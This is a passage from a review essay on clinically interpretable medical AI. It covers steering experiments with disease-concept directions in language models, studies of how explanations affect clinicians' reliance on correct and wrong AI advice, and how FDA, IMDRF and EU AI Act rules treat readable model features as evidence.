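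For each chapter, they averaged the models' sparse features over summaries inside the chapter, subtracted the average over summaries outside it and converted the difference into one direction, which they call a concept centre. The best single feature for each chapter distinguished that chapter's summaries from the others with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models.

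The models did not receive these codes as training labels, but the team used the codes in almost every later step. The codes were used to select which summaries to compare, name each direction, help choose where and how strongly to intervene, and define the right answer in the main test. A match between a concept centre and its chapter is therefore not an independent discovery. The summaries also included the section that states the discharge diagnosis, but the features responded to more than disease names. When the team gave the Qwen models only the name of a diagnosis, on average fewer than three of the ten best features for its chapter became active.

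In the main test, each model read a summary and chose among 17 lettered chapters. Just before the model answered, the team added the concept centre for the correct chapter to its internal numbers and measured how much the probability of the correct letter changed. They used half of the summaries to choose the layer and strength, and reported results for the other half.

The probability rose by 4 to 8 percentage points in the five Qwen models. In the six Gemma models it rose by 0.1 to 1.9 points, and for two of them the result was compatible with no effect. Random directions of the same size generally raised it less, and in some models they lowered it. In two Gemma models, however, the concept centre raised the probability no more than random directions did.

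The printed prompt also gives the wrong ICD-9 code ranges for several disease chapters. For example, it lists circulatory disease as 460–519, which is the range for respiratory disease. If the models received the prompt in this form, the error could affect the scores, because a model that followed the ranges could choose a different letter from one that followed the chapter names.

The test shows that a concept centre can influence an answer, which correlations could not show. It is weaker evidence that the models normally rely on the concept centre, because choosing which direction to add based on the diagnosis code partly gave them a hint. Subtracting the direction lowered the probability of the correct letter, which is closer to a test of normal use. The most direct test would be to remove the concept centre from an otherwise unchanged model and measure how many fewer questions it answers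 correctly.

The answer was also easiest to change at a different layer from the one where the concept was easiest to read. In one Qwen model, varying the strength of the added direction changed the probability by 28 percentage points at some layers and by only 2 at others, although the concept was about equally easy to read at both.

II-Medical-8B, a model fine-tuned for medicine, had an even wider gap between representing the diseases and using those representations to answer. Its internal numbers clearly separated the chapters, yet it gave the same letter for about 98% of summaries and was right only 6% of the time. Adding the correct concept centre raised the probability of the right letter from 6% to about 14%. Checking only whether the model represented the diseases would not have revealed that its answers were almost useless.

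## Do clinicians judge AI better when its features look familiar?

Doctors at work see a prediction, perhaps with a picture or a list of features, and must decide whether to act on it. They cannot remove a latent axis and run the model again. Familiar features would be useful if they helped doctors follow good advice and overrule bad advice. Few researchers have tested this with latent axes, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of explanation, such as heatmaps, similar past cases and cited sources.

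### Reported trust and appropriate reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Researchers measure trust by asking doctors how much they trust a model, and reliance by checking whether doctors change their decisions to agree with it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) notes that clinicians may say they are sceptical of AI advice but still rely on it.

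Reliance is appropriate when a doctor accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that ignoring correct advice can harm clinical performance, just as over-reliance can.

Suppose a doctor and an AI initially disagree about 100 patients. The AI is right about 60 of them and the doctor about the other 40.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
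|---|---|---|
| Doctor's trust rating (out of 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Correct advice accepted | 36 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 32 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Correct final decisions | 68 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

The explanation raises the doctor's trust in the AI, and the doctor follows its advice in 72 cases instead of 44. But the doctor accepts more of both the good and the bad advice, and makes four fewer correct decisions.

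With a more accurate AI, the same change in behaviour would look like a success. If the AI were right in 80 of the 100 disagreements, correct decisions would rise from 64 to 72, even though the doctor had become much worse at catching its mistakes. A good experiment therefore includes wrong advice and reports doctors' responses to it separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, however, used only cases with correct advice, and acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

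### When the advice is wrong

After regulatory guidance called for explanations as a protection against model errors, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) provided an early test of that idea. The study asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians judged two cases without AI and six with AI predictions. Three of those predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

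| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are from a baseline of 73%. According to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps should have exposed the bias because they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet clinicians who saw the heatmaps regained only about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

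This result is discouraging for clinical alignment because an irrelevant feature was not an effective warning, even though doctors who know which features make sense should notice one that doesn't. Heatmaps may be too vague, and doctors might have found it easier to reject a feature labelled "bone density".

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues against relying on explanations and cites the 9.1-point fall with them, but omits the larger fall without them. The experiment shows that heatmaps failed to prevent the harm, but it doesn't show that they caused it.

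*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how sources that seem to support an AI's answer can mislead doctors. The study tested CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources. They judged whether each source supported the answer and could revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

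| Physician's behaviour | No source seemed supportive | At least one source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's correct one | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

It was sensible for the physicians to follow answers that seemed well supported. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one source supportive, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But when an answer seemed well supported and was wrong, the physicians had little protection against following it. Similarly, a familiar disease feature could be a real sign of a good prediction in most cases but make the remaining errors harder for clinicians to reject.

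Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the apparent support in this comparison, and a physician who already found a wrong answer plausible may have been more willing both to approve its sources and to adopt it. The figures for resisting wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions.

Physicians can sometimes correct poor AI advice that comes without an explanation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied an AI system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system finds earlier patients who are close to the current one in its latent space and uses them to estimate the risk of death under twelve treatment plans.

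The team gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult cases, for which five experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. It randomly assigned each physician one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, several options to consider or several options to avoid. Always following the single recommendation would have produced an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw it chose optimally 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

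Physicians who saw the single recommendation chose that plan more often than unaided physicians did (27% against 8%). The team found no clear sign that they followed good recommendations more often than poor ones. But when the recommendation was poor, they were more likely to choose a slightly different plan, which was often much better. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient. The experiment did not test explanations, but it shows that doctors can catch some errors by assessing the patient themselves, even if they know nothing about the model's features.

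### Do familiar explanations do better?

Two melanoma studies come closest to testing familiarity. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system whose explanations closely matched those clinicians gave. Clinicians trusted this system more than a conventional AI and were more confident in their diagnoses, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone.

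The second result directly supports the idea that familiar features help. But average accuracy cannot show whether the dermatologists became better at rejecting wrong advice or simply followed a good model more often.

Nicolson and colleagues tested a less familiar kind of explanation. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated fetal age from each of 65 ultrasound images of the head. They did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image to similar parts of images from the model's training data.

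| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Neither the further fall in error nor the rise in appropriate reliance was statistically significant. When they saw the explanations, six clinicians improved by up to 7.1 days and four got worse by up to 4.6 days. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the small average gain. The model alone had an error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by always adopting its estimate.

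Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations did not fit how sonographers think. Sonographers usually measure structures and compare the measurements with a growth chart, but the explanations required comparing images by eye. If they are right, explanations based on familiar measurements might work better, though the study did not compare the two kinds.

Familiarity may also matter less than relevance to the individual patient. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a radiology experiment in which explanations of features in the current image improved accuracy more than explanations using general examples. A traversal is more like a general example, because it does not show how much an axis raised a particular patient's risk.

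A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* compared clinicians and lay people diagnosing skin conditions with AI. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that explanations made lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. DHInsights reports that clinicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. Clinicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations from a language model and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. This resistance protects patients when the clinician is right, but it could also lead a clinician to reject correct advice that depends on an unfamiliar feature.

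Adding explanations to AI support improves people's task performance only slightly on average, according to *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which combined results from 27 articles, not all of them about medicine. The comparisons between AI with and without explanations covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

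The medical evidence is similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In the same review, trust rose in some studies and fell in others, including two where the AI explained wrong advice. Trust should fall when the advice is wrong, so higher trust is not a success in itself.

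*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports more favourable results, with higher trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But one of its examples, a rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among neurosurgeons given AI assistance with explanations, does not separate the benefit of the explanations from the benefit of the AI.

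*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an exception, a study that varied whether the advice was correct and found that explanations helped clinicians accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. The review also found that clinicians in some studies relied too heavily on AI advice, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

### Six clinicians and fifty cases

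*An explainable deep learning framework for biosensing data interpretation in biomedical engineering* (Yang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) provides the evidence closest to latent axes. Its model reads signals from body sensors, such as ECGs, and can draw a latent trajectory, the path a patient's latent numbers follow over time. Six clinicians from cardiology and critical care classified 50 cases with the model's predictions alone, and with the predictions plus heatmaps, uncertainty scores and latent trajectories.

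| | Predictions alone | With the added displays |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 74.2% | 83.5% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Time per case (seconds) | 14.3 | 12.8 |

The clinicians said that sharp turns in a trajectory often coincided with events such as the start of an irregular heart rhythm. Several found that the trajectory's shape and smoothness helped them tell stable patients from deteriorating ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent space matches clinical intuition and that such trajectories are suitable for medical practice.

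This goes well beyond the evidence. The clinicians saw all three displays together, so the heatmaps or uncertainty scores could account for the whole improvement. The paper does not say whether the team randomised the order of the two conditions, and it does not report separately how clinicians responded to wrong predictions.

The gain could also have come from clinicians deferring to the model more. The model was 91.9% accurate on the dataset that supplied the cases. If the 50 cases were typical, clinicians could have raised their score from 74% to 92% by copying every prediction. Their score rose to 83.5%, with higher trust and faster decisions, as one would expect if the displays simply persuaded them to copy more predictions.

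The study also had only six clinicians, so a simple test that counts how many improved would reach the usual 5% significance level only if all six did. The paper calls the gain significant but reports only averages, so readers cannot tell whether most clinicians improved or only one or two did.

The agreement with clinical intuition is also partly built in, because Yang and colleagues designed the model to classify health states and used known links between signals, such as the one between breathing and heartbeat, to shape its latent space. A study of this size can suggest what to test next and show that clinicians can read a latent trajectory, but it is too small to show that latent trajectories improve their judgement.

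### How five doctors produced a 100% trust score

Al-bakri, Wan Bejuri and colleagues (2025), in *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer’s Disease*, surveyed five doctors about a model that combines brain scans with clinical data. They report a trust score of 100%, using this formula:

trust score = (participants who trust the model / all participants) × 100%

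One doctor fully trusted the model. The other four trusted it conditionally, meaning they understood the diagnosis but wanted further clarification. Counting only full trust would have given a score of 20%. One of the five is listed as "Neutral" about explainable AI in the table of individual responses.

The survey asked doctors what they thought of the explanations but did not test whether they could reject a wrong diagnosis. The doctors were pleased that the heatmaps highlighted the brain's lateral ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that enlarge in Alzheimer's disease. But the developers had given the model only middle slices of each scan, chosen because they show the ventricles clearly. The familiar feature that reassured the doctors therefore came partly from the developers' choice of images. Al-bakri and colleagues call the survey a pilot and advise caution because of its size.

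### What clinicians ask for

Interviews are better for learning what clinicians want than for measuring how well they judge AI. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they used a model that suggests which of four treatments a patient needs. The model was trained on labels from psychologists' past decisions, so it was not label-free.

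The psychologists paid most attention to plots of the model's uncertainty, which showed them when a case needed a closer look. They also liked explanations that used familiar questionnaire scores. In one invented case, where all the scores were low, the explanation helped several of them notice an overlooked answer in which the patient reported a phobia. The readable explanation was useful because the psychologists could check that answer in the patient's record themselves.

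They also wanted the model to use patients' own written descriptions and to check for suicide risk. Some would let it send clear cases to an interview, but not diagnose patients or turn them away.

Kelly and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from reasoning that matches the user's expectations, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evidence of performance. Clinical alignment mainly encourages intrinsic trust. All five psychologists expressed general trust in the model, although the interviewers had given them no evidence of its validity. They wanted that evidence before using the model in practice. One psychologist trusted the model more because it agreed with their own judgment, but added, "who knows if I’m wrong and this is wrong as well". Agreement is a poor way to detect an error that the doctor and the model share, because it reassures the doctor whether both are right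 or both are wrong.

In other studies, clinicians wanted practical guidance more than technical detail. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result in their normal work. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for handling errors and uncertainty. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* found that health professionals wanted short, relevant explanations they could act on, and that many had trouble interpreting SHAP values.

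A traversal alone meets few of these requests. It can show a cardiologist a recognisable QRS complex, but it does not show how uncertain the prediction is, what to do next or who is responsible if the model is wrong.

### Tested performance or readable models?

Medical researchers and philosophers disagree about whether doctors need to understand a model. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put tested accuracy ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still use lithium without fully understanding its effects. Good trials justified both treatments, and plausible theories have often misled medicine. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify individual decisions and that thorough validation is a more direct way to make AI safe.

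One clinician in the ultrasound study took the same view, writing that they needed no explanation beyond proof that the algorithm was accurate. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* also favors verification over explanation.

The main reply is that a test covers only the conditions under which researchers ran it. Aspirin is the same in every hospital, but an ECG model may receive data from different machines, software and patients. Understanding the model's features can help developers predict where it will fail. For example, FactorECG's use of ST elevation to detect a weak heart suggested that it might do worse in general screening than in a hospital. Supporters of validation can answer that developers still need to test such a suspicion in the new setting, and that only testing there can find failures nobody suspected.

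The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. A separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the original model perfectly would make that model unnecessary. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produces the prediction. Rudin also argued that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes, especially when the data consist of meaningful measurements.

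Raw ECG voltages are a harder case, since the most readable model that Patlatzoglou and colleagues tested was much less accurate than the best black box. FactorECG came closer to the accuracy of a conventional network, but it is only partly interpretable in Rudin's sense, because doctors can read the formula that combines its axes but not the neural network that turns the heartbeat into those axes.

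Interpretability also doesn't guarantee that doctors will use a model well. The ultrasound model was adapted from ProtoPNet, an interpretable design that Rudin helped develop, and some clinicians did worse when they saw its reasoning. Even if an explanation matches the model's reasoning exactly, the clinician still has to recognise when that reasoning is bad. Rudin's supporters could reasonably reply that the clinicians had no experience with this kind of explanation and might improve with training.

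People with intermediate views consider what each explanation is supposed to help someone do. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, point out that an explanation can persuade without providing much evidence that a prediction is dependable. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends telling clinicians about a system's intended use, limitations, uncertainty and supporting evidence, so they can decide whether to trust, check or reject its output. On this view, developers should test how an explanation affects decisions, as they would test any other part of the product.

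The experiments fit this view best. They give little reason to rely on a model because its features look familiar, but in some cases a clear explanation helped clinicians notice something they had missed.

Researchers could test familiarity itself by changing only the explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, the team kept the AI's recommended insulin doses but shuffled the reasons given for them, without telling the clinicians. A similar ECG study could give every cardiologist the same mixture of correct and wrong predictions. One group would see no explanation, another would see traversals of the axes behind each prediction, and a third would see equally familiar traversals of axes that the prediction did not use. If the second and third groups accepted and rejected the same advice, the familiar pictures would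 be affecting decisions without telling the cardiologists anything useful about the prediction.

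## What do regulators accept as evidence, and where would agreement count?

Regulators decide whether a company may sell medical software, often before many doctors have used it. If a model's latent axes match known disease features, its developer could offer the match as evidence that the software's output relates to a disease, as a way for clinicians to check a recommendation, or as a step toward meeting a duty to be transparent. The match can help with all three, but regulators also expect tests of how well the software performs.

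### Linking an output to a disease

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators, divides the evidence for medical software into three parts in *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017). The examples in the last column apply each part to software that predicts who will benefit from a resynchronization pacemaker.

| Part | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
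| Valid clinical association | Does medical evidence link the output to the condition? | Is there good reason to think that the electrical pattern behind the score affects who benefits? |
| Analytical validation | Does the software turn its input into an accurate and repeatable output? | Does the same heartbeat always get the same score? |
| Clinical validation | Does the output achieve its purpose in the intended patients and setting? | Does the score identify non-responders among real candidates for the pacemaker? |

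All medical software needs all three parts, but agreement is relevant mainly to the first. For example, FactorECG's ninth axis tracks left bundle branch block, which trials had already linked to a benefit from the pacemaker. That match is a medical reason to expect the score to be related to the treatment's effect. The IMDRF accepts existing evidence for such a link, including guidelines and published research, as well as new analyses and trials.

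However, the association has to involve the software's output, and FactorECG outputs a risk of non-response rather than a position on the ninth axis. The match is relevant because a readable formula shows how much that axis contributes to the risk. If a black box contains an axis for bundle branch block, the developer still has to show that the output depends on that axis.

An association can be novel even if the features behind it are familiar. The IMDRF calls an association well established if sources such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies document it, and novel if the software involves, for example, new inputs, algorithms or uses. A risk score that no guideline mentions would probably count as novel even if textbooks named every axis behind it. A novel association is acceptable, but the developer may need more evidence. Glyph's unnamed liver pattern could therefore support a product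 if new studies established what it predicts.

Agreement can also contribute to analytical validation when the output is itself a known measurement. If a company sold the breathing-test axis as a way to measure FVC, the axis's 0.96 correlation with FVC would be direct evidence about accuracy, but not enough on its own. If FVC varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1 litre, the best straight-line conversion from the axis would still have a typical error of about 0.28 litres. The company would also have to show that repeated tests gave consistent results.

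For clinical validation, the developer has to test the software in its target population and for its intended use. The IMDRF defines a clinically meaningful output as one with a positive impact on health, but it counts outcomes related to the software's function, such as diagnosis or risk prediction, as part of that impact. A developer can therefore meet the clinical validation requirement by showing that predictions are accurate, without a trial showing that patients live longer.

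Developers may reuse data from a different intended use if they can justify the extrapolation. A known disease feature could help justify it, because a physiological explanation gives some reason to expect a result to carry over. The feature can also be a reason not to extrapolate. For example, FactorECG's use of ST elevation counts against extending its results to general screening.

The IMDRF also recommends having the evidence reviewed by someone who had no significant part in developing the software and has nothing to gain from it. This matters most for software that diagnoses or treats serious conditions, or that guides care in critical ones. The reviewer could check the names developers give to latent axes.

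The framework is not law, and each country decides how to use it. EU guidance on clinical evidence for medical software, published by the European Commission, takes concepts from it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted its own version in December 2017 but withdrew it on January 7, 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). McCarty (2026) wrote in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* that the withdrawal seemed to fit a recent relaxation of digital health regulation. The law still requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and the FDA has continued to ask for analytical and clinical evidence in individual cases.

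### Helping a clinician review a recommendation

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the FDA updated its interpretation in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics has published a transcript, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

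1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

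Readable features appear to help software meet the fourth criterion. A cardiologist who can see that a wide QRS complex raised a patient's score can check the tracing and judge whether the score is justified. But most models that learn recognisable features without labels fail the first criterion, so they don't qualify for the exemption, however readable their features are.

The FDA treats an ECG waveform, and even a single QRS complex, as a pattern, so software that measures repeated complexes or looks for abnormalities in them is a device. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that reads just five successive gaps between heartbeats from a patient's record and recommends further testing. CT scans and digital images of tissue count as medical images, so software that analyses them is also a device. The breathing-test model would probably be a device too, because it analyses a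 continuous signal and the FDA gives breathing patterns from a sleep apnoea monitor as an example of a pattern.

Software that starts from a doctor's written findings has a better chance. The FDA accepts radiologists' reports, ECG reports on which a professional has noted atrial fibrillation, and single laboratory results as medical information. In principle, a tool using Glyph's features from reports or laboratory results could meet the first criterion, but one using its scan features could not. The FDA can treat similar uses of blood tests differently. It allows software to interpret a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggest fluids, but treats software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's series of blood tests as a device.

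#### What independent review requires

A recognisable feature meets only part of the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that developers explain, in plain language:

- who should use the software, and for which patients
- what information it needs and why that information is relevant
- how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and on whose data
- which facts about the patient matter to the recommendation, and which are missing or unreliable

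The FDA also expects recommendations to use information whose meaning the intended professional can understand independently. Agreement could help to meet this condition, since a doctor can understand "calcium in the heart's arteries" but not "feature 2,731." But a name is useful only if it is accurate. Some of Glyph's automated descriptions combined distinct findings, and a doctor who took one literally could misunderstand the basis for a recommendation.

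In one FDA example that resembles a modern medical AI product, software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the label describes its purpose, users and patients. The FDA would still regulate it as a device because the label does not adequately disclose which information the software considers, doctors cannot tell whether the development and test data were independent, and nothing shows which key variables influenced a recommendation.

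Latent axes with familiar names might help with the last of these problems if they are the variables that produced the recommendation. A surrogate model might list different variables. The names would not supply the missing facts about inputs and datasets, which doctors need to judge whether the results apply to their patients.

The criterion also assumes that a doctor with enough information and time can catch a bad recommendation. In one experiment, however, biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and adding heatmaps restored little of the lost accuracy. The FDA considers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, to be worse when a decision is urgent. It therefore excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, however clear the software's explanations are.

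#### What changed in January 2026

The third criterion normally requires software to inform a professional's judgement, for example with a list of options, and not to issue a specific diagnosis or instruction. The main change in the new guidance is that the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) lists this change among the key ones.

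As an example of software it treats leniently, the FDA describes a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The leniency ends if the software predicts an event within 24 hours, or if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. The familiarity of the software's inputs therefore matters in this part of US policy, and those inputs stay the same even if researchers later find that features inside the model match known disease features.

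Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* notes that the rule on images and signals is largely unchanged from the 2022 version. Lawyers disagreed about how much the wider policy had changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found no fundamental deregulatory shift in the new guidance. Sheppard Mullin saw a significant shift in the FDA's approach, but its assessment also covered a new policy on wellness products and the withdrawal of the three-part framework. In practice, a label-free model that reads ECGs or scans is still a device if its purpose is medical.

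### Meeting a duty to be transparent

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint guiding principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies describe transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development and performance and, when available, its logic. They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic.

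The words "when available" allow for a model that nobody can fully explain. The principles also list the logic alongside other information that doctors and patients need. A traversal could help a company describe how an ECG model works, but it would not supply any of that other information. The principles are recommendations and do not require a company to use interpretable features.

The FDA covered similar topics in draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The draft recommends that companies describe the model, its data and its performance, and includes a sample model card, a short standard summary of these facts. Even final FDA guidance is not binding unless it cites a law or regulation. But the agency can set binding conditions when it authorises a new type of device, including what the label must disclose.

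#### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further because its requirements are law. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. This includes much diagnostic software.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions have to cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance in particular groups of people. They also have to describe any technical means of explaining the output. Agreement with known disease features could make such an explanation easier to understand, because a cardiologist already knows what a wide QRS complex is. The information on accuracy, risks and group performance still has to come from tests.

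Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. It mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid. A hospital could therefore use traversals to train staff, but a picture that made doctors less willing to override a wrong prediction would undermine human oversight.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions. This right could be a legal reason to make features readable, but only for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software for triaging emergency patients. It doesn't cover a diagnostic device that is high-risk only because of medical device law.

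The high-risk requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, 2026, changed the timetable, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements now start on December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The original Act had set August 2027 for those products.

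Device law applies in the meantime, so European companies already need clinical evidence. From 2028 they will have to comply with both sets of rules. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports that the negotiators did not create a separate approach for medical technology. A European Commission proposal from December 2025, described in Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), could still change this by making device law the main framework for medical AI.

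### The FDA's paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments. The paper sets no policy, and the FDA states that the paper is not even draft guidance. The FDA also leaves open whether carrying out the ideas in it would require new legal powers. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) linked the paper to the US administration's aim of bringing AI medical products to market faster.

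According to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the paper defines generative AI as models that emulate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic content. Taken literally, this definition covers a VAE, whose decoder produces synthetic heartbeats. It is less clear whether the FDA would apply the paper's ideas to a device that uses a VAE internally but reports only a risk score. The agency says it regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such.

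According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA would judge risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. A cardiovascular risk score that only informs a doctor is at the lower end of the first scale, and software that acts without supervision is at the top.

The amount of evidence would depend on this risk, and the tests would follow a competency-based approach modelled on how medicine assesses doctors. Nobody tests a new doctor on every case they might meet. Instead, examiners test a range of skills, and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. For software, the FDA suggests testing up to ten capabilities in four groups:

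| Group | Capabilities tested |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, and admitting uncertainty |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, and communication |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers to repeated or reworded inputs, and performance in different groups of people |
| Agentic conduct | Safe planning, noticing errors in other tools, and pausing for human approval |

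Companies would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The least demanding way is to test the software on data from past patients. A company could also run the software silently alongside normal care, have actors play patients, or ask clinicians to judge its output on real cases. The most rigorous option is a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and can assign treatments at random. The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study.

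None of the ten capabilities is about whether a model's internal features match medical knowledge. The closest are communication, which includes the risk of automation bias, and the handling of uncertainty. The omission makes sense because the method compares software with doctors, and examiners judge doctors by their answers and conduct. An earlier FDA paper on generative AI addressed explanations more explicitly. According to a summary by the Norwegian health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, it suggests that qualitative methods could help describe a model's transparency and explainability.

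Companies would have to test the finished product as users will encounter it, because evidence about the foundation model inside it is not enough. Finding clinically aligned features in an ECG foundation model would therefore not show that a product built on it works. A model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA for device companies to cite, including the model's architecture, training data sources and known failures in healthcare. An analysis of the model's features might fit in this file, but the file would not authorise any use of the model.

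#### Responses

The comment period ended on October 19. Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper they had commented on would inform future guidance.

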